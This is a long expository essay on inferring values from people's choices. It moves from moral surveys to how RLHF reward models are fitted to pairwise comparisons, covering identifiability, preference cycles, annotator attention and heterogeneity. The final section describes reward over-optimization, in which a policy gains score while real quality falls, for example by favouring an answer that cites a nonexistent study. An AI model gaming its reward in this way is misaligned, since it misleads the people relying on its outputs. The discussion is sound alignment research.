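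Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that modellers must describe options as the person understands them. On this approach, a working doctor and a retired one are different options if the difference would change someone's choice. Beck objects that the features that change choices are exactly those the person's motives respond to, so the modeller needs to know about motives after all. Beck's objection goes a little too far, because an experiment can show that retirement changes choices without showing why.

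Beck has a better argument. If we saw Thoma only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranked coffee above tea would summarise Thoma's choices perfectly. But it would be wrong about what produced them, and it would predict the wrong drink on the next meeting day. A survey that includes only working doctors has the same weakness.

Thoma's two steps are good advice for moral surveys, whichever side is right about the word "preference". The fit completes the first step, but researchers need other evidence for the second.

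### Choosing against one's own preference

Sen thinks economists use a single ranking to describe too many things: a person's interests, welfare, choices and idea of what should be done. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list the three motives Sen separates, which are self-interest, sympathy and commitment. You act from sympathy if you help someone because their suffering upsets you, and from commitment if you help because you think you should, whether or not their suffering makes you feel worse.

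Two participants in a kidney survey might both feel drawn to patients with children but think that only medical need should count. The first chooses by need alone, so their weights reflect what they think is right and not what they feel. The second gives in and favours parents, so their weights reflect the feeling instead. A third participant, who sincerely believes that parents should come first, could have the same weights as the second.

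Hausman would not say the first participant chose against a preference, because he takes a preference to be a ranking that covers everything relevant, including the commitment. This part of the disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "preference". The second participant's choices don't show what that person would defend, however we use the word.

Sen addresses this in *Rational Fools* (1977) by adding meta-rankings, which rank a person's rankings. The second participant could rank "go by need alone" above the ranking they actually follow, but they can't express this in a survey that only has them choose between pairs of patients. The Moral Machine's sliders came closer to allowing this, since many users who had favoured high-status characters then chose to treat everyone equally.

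### How a rule becomes a sum

A good fit doesn't show that people judge actions by their results, even though a utility model scores outcomes and picks the highest. Philosophers have a technique called consequentializing, which turns rule-based moral theories into versions of consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. *Consequentializing moral theories* explains that this is done by treating whatever is relevant to an action's rightness under the rule-based theory as relevant to how good the outcome is.

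For example, suppose someone would never make a car swerve into people, however many lives it would save. If the car has to swerve one way or the other, they save the larger group. When each side has at most five people, this function predicts all of their choices between groups of different sizes:

$$U = \text{number of survivors} - 10 \times (1 \text{ if the car swerves into people, otherwise } 0) .$$

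With a 10-point penalty for swerving, swerving to save five people and kill one scores 5 − 10 = −5, while staying on course scores 1. If the car has to swerve either way, the penalty cancels and the option with more survivors scores higher. The person follows a rule and never weighs it against lives, but the formula looks like a calculation of costs and benefits. Like weights that imitate a strict order, the penalty has to be larger if the survey includes larger groups.

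*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* discusses the thesis that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist version that agrees with it about every act. Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that some views have no such version. One difficulty is a theory on which both available acts are wrong, since a consequentialist view permits the option that scores highest, and one of two options always scores at least as high as the other. This exception doesn't help someone analysing a survey, because a participant who has to pick a patient cannot answer that both choices are wrong.

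We therefore can't infer a utilitarian outlook from a utility model's good fit. Isaac (1997) similarly argues in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior* that if people follow rules consistently, an economist can always describe them afterwards as maximizing something. The claim that they maximize is testable only when the economist also says what they want.

The more specific claim that people are utilitarians is testable. A utilitarian would give no weight to swerving or illegal crossing in themselves. Adding penalties for both made Agrawal and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine more accurate, which is some evidence against a purely utilitarian reading of the average answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a utilitarian might try to encourage safe crossing by favouring people who cross legally.

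### What people value and what is right

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) warn against "confusing preferences for values". One of their examples is the utility model that Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine. They point out that "values" can mean what people see as desirable, which researchers can learn through observation, or ethical principles, which observation alone cannot establish. For example, the fact that few people are honest doesn't make dishonesty ethical.

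They use race to illustrate the problem. If people in some culture cared less about a minority, self-driving cars that followed an accurate model of their choices would have the same bias. Designers could leave race out, as the Moral Machine's designers did, but the model would then describe the culture less accurately. Leaving it out would also be an ethical decision that the designers had not learned from the data.

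This argument is mainly about whether people's values are right, not whether their choices express those values. Someone who favours one group of patients out of a prejudice they would disown is not choosing according to their values. If someone else defended the same prejudice after long reflection, it would be one of their values, however wrong. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker touch on the first case when they note that people may choose from personal desires and prejudices. They also accept that it is no fallacy to use a fitted utility just to summarise a culture's preferences.

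Researchers can draw ethical conclusions from choices if they add an ethical premise. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject the general premise that machines should copy people's observed preferences, because people often behave badly. It is easier to defend the narrower premise that when two patients have equal medical claims, a kidney exchange should break the tie in a way the public would endorse on reflection. But applying this premise requires evidence of what the public would endorse on reflection, which choices between patients don't provide.

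### Values without a common measure

A weighted sum also assumes that everything a person values can go on one scale. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that there is no universal scale. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. Walasek and Brown suggest that research value and teaching value have no common measure, so it makes no sense to ask whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. If the selectors consider only these two candidates, they have to decide on research alone or teaching alone.

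A logit model can fit their decisions anyway. Suppose selectors go by research 60 per cent of the time and by teaching the rest of the time. Weights of 0.1 per point of h-index and 0.6 per point of teaching give the first candidate a lead of 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, which yields the correct probability of 60 per cent. We can test whether the selectors make this trade-off by raising the first candidate's h-index to 84. The model now predicts that they will choose this candidate 93 per cent of the time, but selectors who go by one value at a time will still choose this candidate 60 per cent of the time.

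Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, but they argue that its absence would make many puzzling findings about choice less surprising. They restrict their argument to everyday choices, such as those between apartments or cameras, and set aside rights and taboo trade-offs, so it doesn't automatically apply to choices about kidneys.

The war study gives some evidence of trade-offs in moral judgment, because people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them. But it doesn't show that they thought of civilians' and soldiers' lives as amounts of the same thing. Someone who has to choose between two duties may settle on a rate of exchange and still think they have wronged whoever loses. We can learn from a fitted rate how much of one thing people gave up for another, but not whether they thought the gain made up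 for the loss.

### If the function predicted everything

A defender of fitted utilities could reply that a person has no "true values" beyond what a good enough function could capture. Suppose a function predicted every choice a person would make under every change of circumstance, such as after learning that the doctor had retired, after a month's thought, with or without an audience, or with a coin toss on offer. Suppose it also predicted their answer to "Do you endorse this choice?" There would then seem to be no further fact about what the person values.

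Several philosophers' views support this reply. Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many underlying causes. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims about mental states defined by their causal role reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. Dietrich and List disagree, because two explanations that imply the same choices can still attribute different mental processes and experiences to the person. But Dietrich and List expect such differences to affect what people would truthfully report, and the imagined function also predicts reports.

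The reply may well be right that a person's values consist entirely of facts about what they would do and say. But we could not tell from even the complete function which of those facts are the person's values, because it would also predict choices they make when tired, misinformed or under pressure. On Bigman and Gray's question about self-driving cars, for example, the function would correctly predict for many people that they choose to save women when the only alternative is to save men, but choose equal treatment when it is available. To say which answer expresses their values, we need a reason to trust choices made in some circumstances more than in others, and accurate prediction doesn't provide one.

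Real models are nowhere near this function. Ten yes-or-no changes to a kidney survey, such as whether an audience is present or a coin toss is available, would make 1,024 versions. If the weights hardly changed across a varied sample of these versions, that would be good evidence that they reflect the people rather than the survey. But when researchers have made such changes, the results have often shifted. In the war study, the weight on civilians depended on who had been willing to fight, and in Landy and colleagues' research, people favoured direct killing far more often when matching than when choosing.

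### When to call a weight a value

The first test is whether a weight transfers to new tasks. If a participant's choices between patients imply that a decade of life is worth two dependents, researchers could use this ratio, without refitting it, to predict how the participant would fill in a missing number in a matching task or divide a budget between two transplant programmes. A ratio is better for this than a single weight, because people may answer more noisily in one task than in another. Bruhin and colleagues did something similar, with partial success, when they used students' choices about money to predict whether the students would repay trust. Transfer shows that a weight isn't just a product of one kind of question, but it doesn't establish that the weight reflects the person's values, because a prejudice or a habit can transfer too.

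Researchers should also check whether the weight changes when they correct a belief. Participants may count drinking against a patient because they think the transplant will fail sooner. Researchers could tell them that, for these two patients, drinking makes no difference to how long the kidney will last. If the weight on drinking disappears, the participants cared about years of life and used drinking as a clue. If it remains, they may hold drinkers responsible for their illness, or they may not believe the researchers. Asking how long they expect each kidney to last would help show whether they believed the researchers.

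The last check is whether people endorse the weight on reflection. Researchers could describe it in plain words, for example "You gave up about five years of one patient's life to favour another who drank less", show the participant some of the choices behind it, and ask whether they accept drinking as a reason. Because people may agree with any plausible description of themselves, some of the descriptions should come from other participants' weights. If people endorsed 80 per cent of their own descriptions and 75 per cent of other people's, their agreement would be weak evidence that the weights reflect their values. Researchers should ask again some weeks later, after participants have heard the best arguments on both sides. Even then, some people may hide a view that embarrasses them.

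A weight can pass some of these checks and fail others. If the weight on "doctor" transfers to new tasks but disappears when the doctor is retired, we should say that the person values the lives a doctor saves. If a weight on drinking transfers and survives every correction, but the person rejects it as a reason, the model may still predict their choices correctly. But a hospital that used that weight to break ties would be following the person's choices and overriding their judgment of what should count.

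## What a reward model recovers from pairwise comparisons

Developers of AI chatbots also infer what people want from the choices people make. They show annotators a prompt with two possible answers and ask which is better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard method in three stages. Developers first train the chatbot on good examples. They then fit a reward model to the annotators' comparisons. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The second stage uses the same logit fit as the kidney surveys, with two answers in place of two patients.

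### The same fit with a neural network

Write *x* for the prompt, *y*⁺ for the answer the annotator picked, *y*⁻ for the other answer and *r* for the score. Training looks for the scores that minimise

$$L(r) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big) ,$$

where *σ* is the logistic function. Minimising this sum is maximum likelihood again, with scores in place of the patients' weighted sums.

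The match is especially close in an experiment from *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), which used an existing language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and fitted only one weight for each number. This is logistic regression on feature differences, except that no researcher chose the features. Unlike a kidney study, which can report a weight on dependents, a reward model outputs only scores, so we need to know what we can learn about those scores from the comparisons.

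### No common zero

Take any reward model and add an amount *c*(*x*) to the score of every answer to prompt *x*. The amount can be different for every prompt. The gap between two answers to the same prompt stays the same:

$$[r(x,y) + c(x)] - [r(x,y') + c(x)] = r(x,y) - r(x,y') .$$

Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the new scores fit every comparison exactly as well as the old ones. A separate constant is therefore free for each prompt, whereas in the kidney surveys one constant was free for all the patients together.

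Suppose two answers to a medical question score 3 and 1, and two answers to a coding question score 0.5 and −1.5. Adding 10 to both coding scores would fit the comparisons equally well, so they don't show that the better coding answer is worse than the poorer medical one. A trained network does produce specific scores, but the difference in level between one prompt's scores and another's comes from the network's design and training, not from the annotators' choices.

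The constant added to each prompt's scores cancels when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt, or compares two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts. But it can change the result if the developer blocks every answer that scores below zero, or concludes from average scores that a chatbot is better at medicine than at coding. To give different prompts a common zero, annotators would have to compare answers across prompts, for example by judging which of two people got the better answer to their own question.

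The same freedom remains when developers train the chatbot directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). As Raheja and Pochhi explain, the score that this method implies for an answer is

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x) .$$

Here *π* is the probability that the trained chatbot gives the answer, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before this training, and *κ* controls how much training can change the chatbot. *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would change *Z* correspondingly but would not change the trained chatbot.

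### Which preferences a score can represent

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of assuming that annotators have utilities. If annotators compared two answers to a prompt 100 times and chose the first answer 70 times, the data encode a preference, *ω*, of 70 per cent for that answer over the other. Every set of comparisons encodes such percentages, however the annotators made their choices.

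A Bradley–Terry score can reproduce these percentages exactly if and only if each answer has a single positive number *h* such that, for every pair that annotators compared,

$$\frac{\omega(y \text{ beats } y')}{1 - \omega(y \text{ beats } y')} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')} .$$

The score is then the logarithm of *h*. The values of *h* are the strengths in the original Bradley–Terry model, with a separate set for each prompt.

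One way to meet the condition involves no judgment of the pairs at all. Imagine that a developer draws every "winner" from a good chatbot and every "loser" from a bad one, independently of each other. Answer A makes up 20 per cent of the good chatbot's output and 5 per cent of the bad one's. Answer B makes up 10 and 20 per cent. The odds that A is the winner when the two meet are

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.05} = 8 = \frac{0.20/0.05}{0.10/0.20} .$$

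So *h* is 4 for A and 0.5 for B, and the same calculation works for any other pair. The Bradley–Terry model fits these data perfectly, but its score measures only how much more typical an answer is of one chatbot than of the other. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that data of this kind could have produced any percentages the model can represent. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that anyone weighed the two answers against each other.

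The condition can fail when the winner depends on the loser, for example because someone wrote the better answer by editing the worse one. It also fails when preferences form a cycle.

### A three-answer cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 for each pair. If every answer had its own *h*, the three odds would multiply to 1, because each *h* would appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator. They multiply to about 12.7, so no scores can reproduce these preferences.

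Training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, meaning the one that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n \left[\omega \log \frac{\omega}{p} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-p}\right] ,$$

where *p* is the model's prediction for a pair and *n* is how often annotators compared that pair. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the true percentage. Because of the factor *n*, training cares most about the pairs that the developer showed most often. The table gives the result for four mixes of 1,000 comparisons.

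| A or B | B or C | C or A | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a third | a third | a third | three-way tie |
| 800 | 100 | 100 | A, C, B |
| 100 | 800 | 100 | B, A, C |
| 100 | 100 | 800 | C, B, A |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, but any of the three answers can rank first, depending on which pair the developer showed most often.

In the second row, A scores 0.34 above C, and C scores 0.34 above B. The model predicts that A beats B 66 per cent of the time, which is close to the truth. It also wrongly predicts that A usually beats C and that C usually beats B. It would be right on 62 per cent of held-out comparisons from the same mix, not far below the 70 per cent maximum for any model. If the three pairs were equally common, it would be right on only 43 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

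More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on two sets of artificial preferences, one that a score could represent and one that it couldn't. They designed the sets so that the same scores came closest to both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the networks got equally close to those scores in both cases. The average error in predicted percentages fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points when a score could represent the preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it couldn't.

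The choice of pairs also matters when scores exist, because some comparisons provide little information about the differences a developer later needs. The researchers fitted reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests to a chatbot. Training on two safety-focused datasets gave accuracies of 74 and 75 per cent, and training on the dataset that the test requests came from gave 82 per cent. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for this test, so the figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

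### Close in value or hard to tell apart

Even without a cycle in the majorities, a score can misrepresent what annotators would conclude if they looked carefully. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators who have limited time and miss things. The log odds that an annotator picks the first answer are

$$\ell = \eta + a\,\Delta .$$

*Δ* is how much better the annotator would judge the first answer to be after considering everything relevant. *a* is attention, which is small when the difference is hard to notice. *η* is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. An even split can mean that the answers are about equally good (*Δ* near zero) or that annotators couldn't see the difference (*a* near zero). The standard fit treats both cases as a small gap in score.

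In Xing's example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but attention differs between pairs. B and C might be short answers that differ in one obvious line, while A is a long report whose merits take an hour to check. The table uses one of the sizes for which Xing reports the result holds. The last column comes from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

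| Pair | True gap | Attention | Choose the first | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most annotators pick the better answer. They prefer A to B, but the fitted model ranks B above A because B's easy win over C raises B's score so much. In this example, a developer who ignored the fit and followed the majority in each pair would get the ranking right.

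That remedy works only if annotators have no defaults. Xing's Proposition 3 shows that choice probabilities alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. For any rewards and any levels of attention we like, setting *η* = *ℓ* − *aΔ* for each pair reproduces the data exactly. If 60 per cent of annotators pick A over B, the log odds are about 0.4, and all of these explanations fit:

- A is better by 0.4, attention is 1, and there is no default.
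- A is better by 4, attention is 0.1, and there is no default.
- B is better by 1, attention is 0.5, and a default of 0.9 favours A.

In the third case, annotators might pick A because it sounds more confident, though B is correct. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind would reproduce the 60 per cent more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is true. Even if we could rule out defaults, the majorities would give the order of the rewards but not their sizes.

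Low attention also makes comparisons less informative. Halving attention would roughly quadruple the comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better, even if the developer knew the level of attention and there were no defaults. A developer may therefore learn more from a few comparisons that annotators have time to check than from many quick ones.

Xing tested whether real comparisons contain cycles, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no score can represent made up 4.2 per cent of their sum of squares. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5 per cent, and more than 3.5 per cent only one time in twenty.

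A single score per AI model doesn't fit these votes exactly, but it comes close. After allowing for chance, the misfit loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. The result doesn't show that limited attention causes the misfit, as Xing acknowledges, because combining votes from many people on many prompts can create cycles on its own, just as combining the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB does.

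### When annotators disagree

Reward models usually combine comparisons from many annotators without recording who made which. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the model, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they were following.

The paper's 2023 result that the standard fit ranks answers by their Borda count assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be compared. The result explains the reversal in Xing's example. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other two answers. B wins 40 per cent against A and 88 per cent against C, an average of 64 per cent, so B comes first. Without C in the data, A would have come first. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the Borda count too, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

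Borda counts can hurt minorities with strong preferences. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. As in the population where 30 per cent strongly favoured one option, the majority decides even though the minority has much more at stake. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win can lower the average of its main rival, B, by claiming to prefer C to B.

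Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, except in unusual cases, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant doesn't meet this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other advice.

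The researchers also studied a public dataset in which some annotators picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The first column of figures shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
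|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unlabelled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's single score doesn't show that annotators were answering two different questions. The researchers therefore trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of the range, one of these models preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4 per cent of cases and was 66.2 per cent accurate on helpfulness.

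A wide range can be a sign to developers that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't show what is missing. The method counts ordinary noise as hidden context, so an answer can get a wide range either because annotators hold opposite views or because each of them is unsure.

### Why pairs cannot reveal types of annotator

The latent class models sorted car commuters into types, but a developer cannot in general do the same with annotators who each compare only one pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that this holds even with infinitely many annotators.

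The proof uses two groups with opposite tastes. Half the annotators like long answers, with a weight of 2 on length, and the other half dislike them, with a weight of −2. In any pair, the two groups' preferences cancel exactly, so the overall split is always 50–50. Weights of 5 and −5 give the same split, and so does a population that doesn't care about length.

If annotators instead pick the best of three answers, the populations look different. Give a short, a medium and a long answer lengths of 0, 1 and 2. The logit model then predicts these choices:

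| Weights in the two halves | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 and −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| 5 and −5 | 50% | 1% | 50% |

When tastes are strong, nobody prefers the medium answer, so the share of people who choose it shows how divided people are. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an existing theorem from economics, under which, with unlimited people, one choice per person from three or more options is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights.

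The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, the features vary freely, people's weights are unrelated to which answers they see, and extreme weights are rare enough. It also assumes that each person chooses according to the logit formula, with the same amount of noise. A single population with no disagreement could produce the table's second row if people tended to overlook the middle option whenever there were three. The attraction effects found in ethical decisions show that a third option can change people's choices in ways the logit formula rules out.

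In a test with simulated annotators who each made one choice, two types of annotator had exactly opposite personalities. The researchers trained one chatbot for each type their method had found. When annotators chose between two options, the best of these chatbots predicted the two opposite types' preferences with 52 and 55 per cent accuracy. When they chose among three, accuracy rose to 58 per cent for both types. Chatbots trained on plentiful data with the true types labelled reached 76 and 77 per cent, so most of the gap remained even with three options.

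Many varied pairs from the same person would also reveal that person's weights. But the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has far more features than any annotator could cover.

### Repeated answers and the option to abstain

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what an even split between two answers could mean and which extra responses from annotators would show it. Each annotator might waver between the answers, half might always prefer one and half the other, or everyone might think the answers are equally good and pick at random because the form requires a choice.

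| Behind the 50–50 split | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting division | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous choices give only the first column, which is the same in every row. Asking some annotators the same question twice identifies a lasting division, and letting some abstain identifies ties. The researchers count the two choices as +1 and −1 and measure lasting disagreement by the variance of average answers across annotators. They prove that this variance is twice the difference between the first two columns, so it runs from 0 to 1.

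On the kidney pair that split Boerstler and colleagues' participants 53 to 47, two different people would disagree about half the time, but the same person changed their answer only about one time in five. The lasting disagreement is therefore about 0.6, so most of the split came from differences between people.

The right response depends on the cause. Developers can average out wavering, but a lasting division may call for different answers for different users, and a tie may mean that the prompt was unclear. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and they assume that annotators who see a tie choose each answer equally often when forced. People who were undecided about kidney patients leaned towards the more popular patient instead. The researchers point out that anonymous choices reveal even less when this assumption fails.

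Repeats can also help recover average utility, and Aiyer and Shao explain why more are needed as the gap in utility shrinks. If *p* is a person's probability of choosing A, then *n* answers from each person give the averages across people of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*ⁿ. Utility is the log odds of *p*, which no combination of finitely many powers of *p* can reproduce exactly.

Each further power brings the estimate closer, though. In one of their methods, if someone picks A *W* times out of *n*, the estimate of A's lead is

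$$\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1W\right) - \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{n-W}\right) ,$$

where an empty bracket counts as zero. For a person who picks A 75 per cent of the time, the true lead is 1.10. The estimate averages 0.50 with one answer, 1.01 with five and 1.09 with ten. In the 30/70 population, it wrongly puts B ahead on average with up to four answers per person, and correctly puts A ahead from five.

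A more obvious method, which estimates each person's utilities within the allowed limits and averages them, can require far more answers per person. Averaging doesn't cancel its errors, because an estimate for someone at the upper limit can be too low but never too high. Halving the gap the method has to detect can then require four times as many answers per person.

Real datasets rarely contain such repeats. A repeat has to involve the same person, prompt and pair of AI models, and an early release of Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Aiyer and Shao also propose a method that stops asking at random, often after one or two answers, and corrects for stopping early. In one set of their simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, although a few people had to give many. All these methods assume that the amount of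 noise is known and that repeated answers are independent. The second assumption fails if annotators remember their earlier choices.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes another way to stop weak preferences from counting too much and strong ones too little. Aiyer and Shao note that it relies on symmetry assumptions about how utilities differ between people.

### Response times

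An annotator's speed may show how strong a preference is, even when each comparison is made only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses speed in this way to train reward models. It groups comparisons so that speeds are comparable, for example by annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then fits scores that put the chosen option above the rejected one, by a wider margin when the choice was faster relative to others in its group.

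Suppose an annotator makes one fast choice and one slow one, and the model gives the picked answers leads of *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. The method assigns this ranking the probability

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1} .$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for a dummy comparison with a lead of zero, which always comes last and so pushes both leads above zero. If the fast choice has a lead of 2 and the slow one a lead of 0.5, the probability is 0.46. If the leads are swapped, it is 0.14. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would give both cases the same likelihood, because it uses only the choices. When the group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

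The method requires only that stronger preferences produce faster answers within each group. It doesn't need an exact formula linking response time to preference strength. On artificial data, it matched the ordinary fit's performance with 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. The response times in that test were simulated, and the researchers' language-model experiments used agreement between annotators instead of time, so we don't yet know whether real annotators' response times would help as much.

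Response times also can't give different prompts a common zero, because each lead is still a difference between two answers to the same prompt. They don't necessarily reveal differences that annotators overlook, either. If an annotator misses a serious error in a well-written answer, they may pick that answer quickly. The method would then treat the speed as evidence of a strong preference and give the wrong answer a larger lead.

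## What happens when a fitted utility is optimized

Developers fit reward models in order to act on the scores, just as a kidney exchange would act on fitted weights. A model can predict choices well and still be unsuitable for making them, because researchers measure its accuracy on a sample of pairs, whereas an optimizer searches for the option with the highest score. That option may be of a kind that people rarely compared, or it may score highly only because the model lacks a feature that would count against it.

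### Right on 95 per cent of pairs

Suppose a chatbot can give 40 answers to a prompt, all equally likely, and annotators agree on how to rate them, from 1 for the worst to 40 for the best. The worst answer cites a study that doesn't exist. The reward model has no feature for invented studies and gives this answer the highest score because it looks well sourced. It ranks the other 39 correctly.

The 40 answers make 780 pairs, and the bad answer appears in 39 of them. The model gets those 39 wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. If there were 400 answers and the model again misranked only the bad one, its accuracy would be 99.5 per cent. In both cases, a developer who picks the highest-scoring answer gets the worst one.

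A less thorough search does less damage. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers written (N) | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 26.2 |
| 6 | 14% | 30.1 |
| 16 | 33% | 25.8 |
| 40 | 64% | 15.0 |
| 100 | 92% | 4.1 |

Choosing among a few answers helps, because the model is right about most of them. But the more answers the chatbot writes, the more likely one of them is a bad answer that the model scores highly. The average score keeps rising even while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

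### Early measurements

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgments. For one part of the dataset, workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person described. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded those on which people substantially disagreed. The researchers then fitted a utility function with the same logistic formula that reward models use. The version based on RoBERTa-large correctly ordered 79.5 per cent of test pairs and 62.9 per cent of a deliberately harder set.

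Some of the fitted utilities were absurd. "Everyone on Earth died" ranked above being in a severe car accident. The utility of winning $100,000 was 15.2, but it was 14.9 for $101,000 and 11.5 for $101,101. In a logit model, these utilities predict that 98 per cent of people would rather win $100,000 than $101,101.

Such errors barely affect test accuracy if few test pairs involve similar comparisons. The examples that Hendrycks and colleagues print compare similar scenarios, such as learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday or at one's wedding. Workers also judged pleasantness for a single person, so their rankings probably contained little information about how much worse a disaster is when it kills more people. An agent that used this utility function to choose between the two disasters would choose the death of everyone. The researchers describe the dataset as a way to "measure,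 but not load, ethical knowledge", and they did not propose using the utility function to make such choices.

In the same year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured over-optimization with human judges. The researchers trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained summarizers to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

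The second term penalises the summarizer for moving away from its original behaviour, so a smaller *κ* allows stronger optimization. People compared summaries produced at several optimization strengths with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with stronger optimization, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually, the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

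The study also shows that a measure can lose accuracy even when nobody has optimized it. ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, matched people's judgments in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the original models. When the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback, it matched them in only about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

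Newer training methods have not removed the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimization in best-of-N selection and in direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model.

### How much optimization the data can support

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimize, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, of which a fraction *p* are relevant to a given prompt. The optimizer has no information about any other answer, so it can at best find the best of those. A second limit is *K*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized chatbot and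 the original, which measures how far optimization has moved it. Together they give

$$\text{average gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} .$$

If every answer is relevant and *K* is large, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. Increasing *K* well beyond log(*pM*) brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization.

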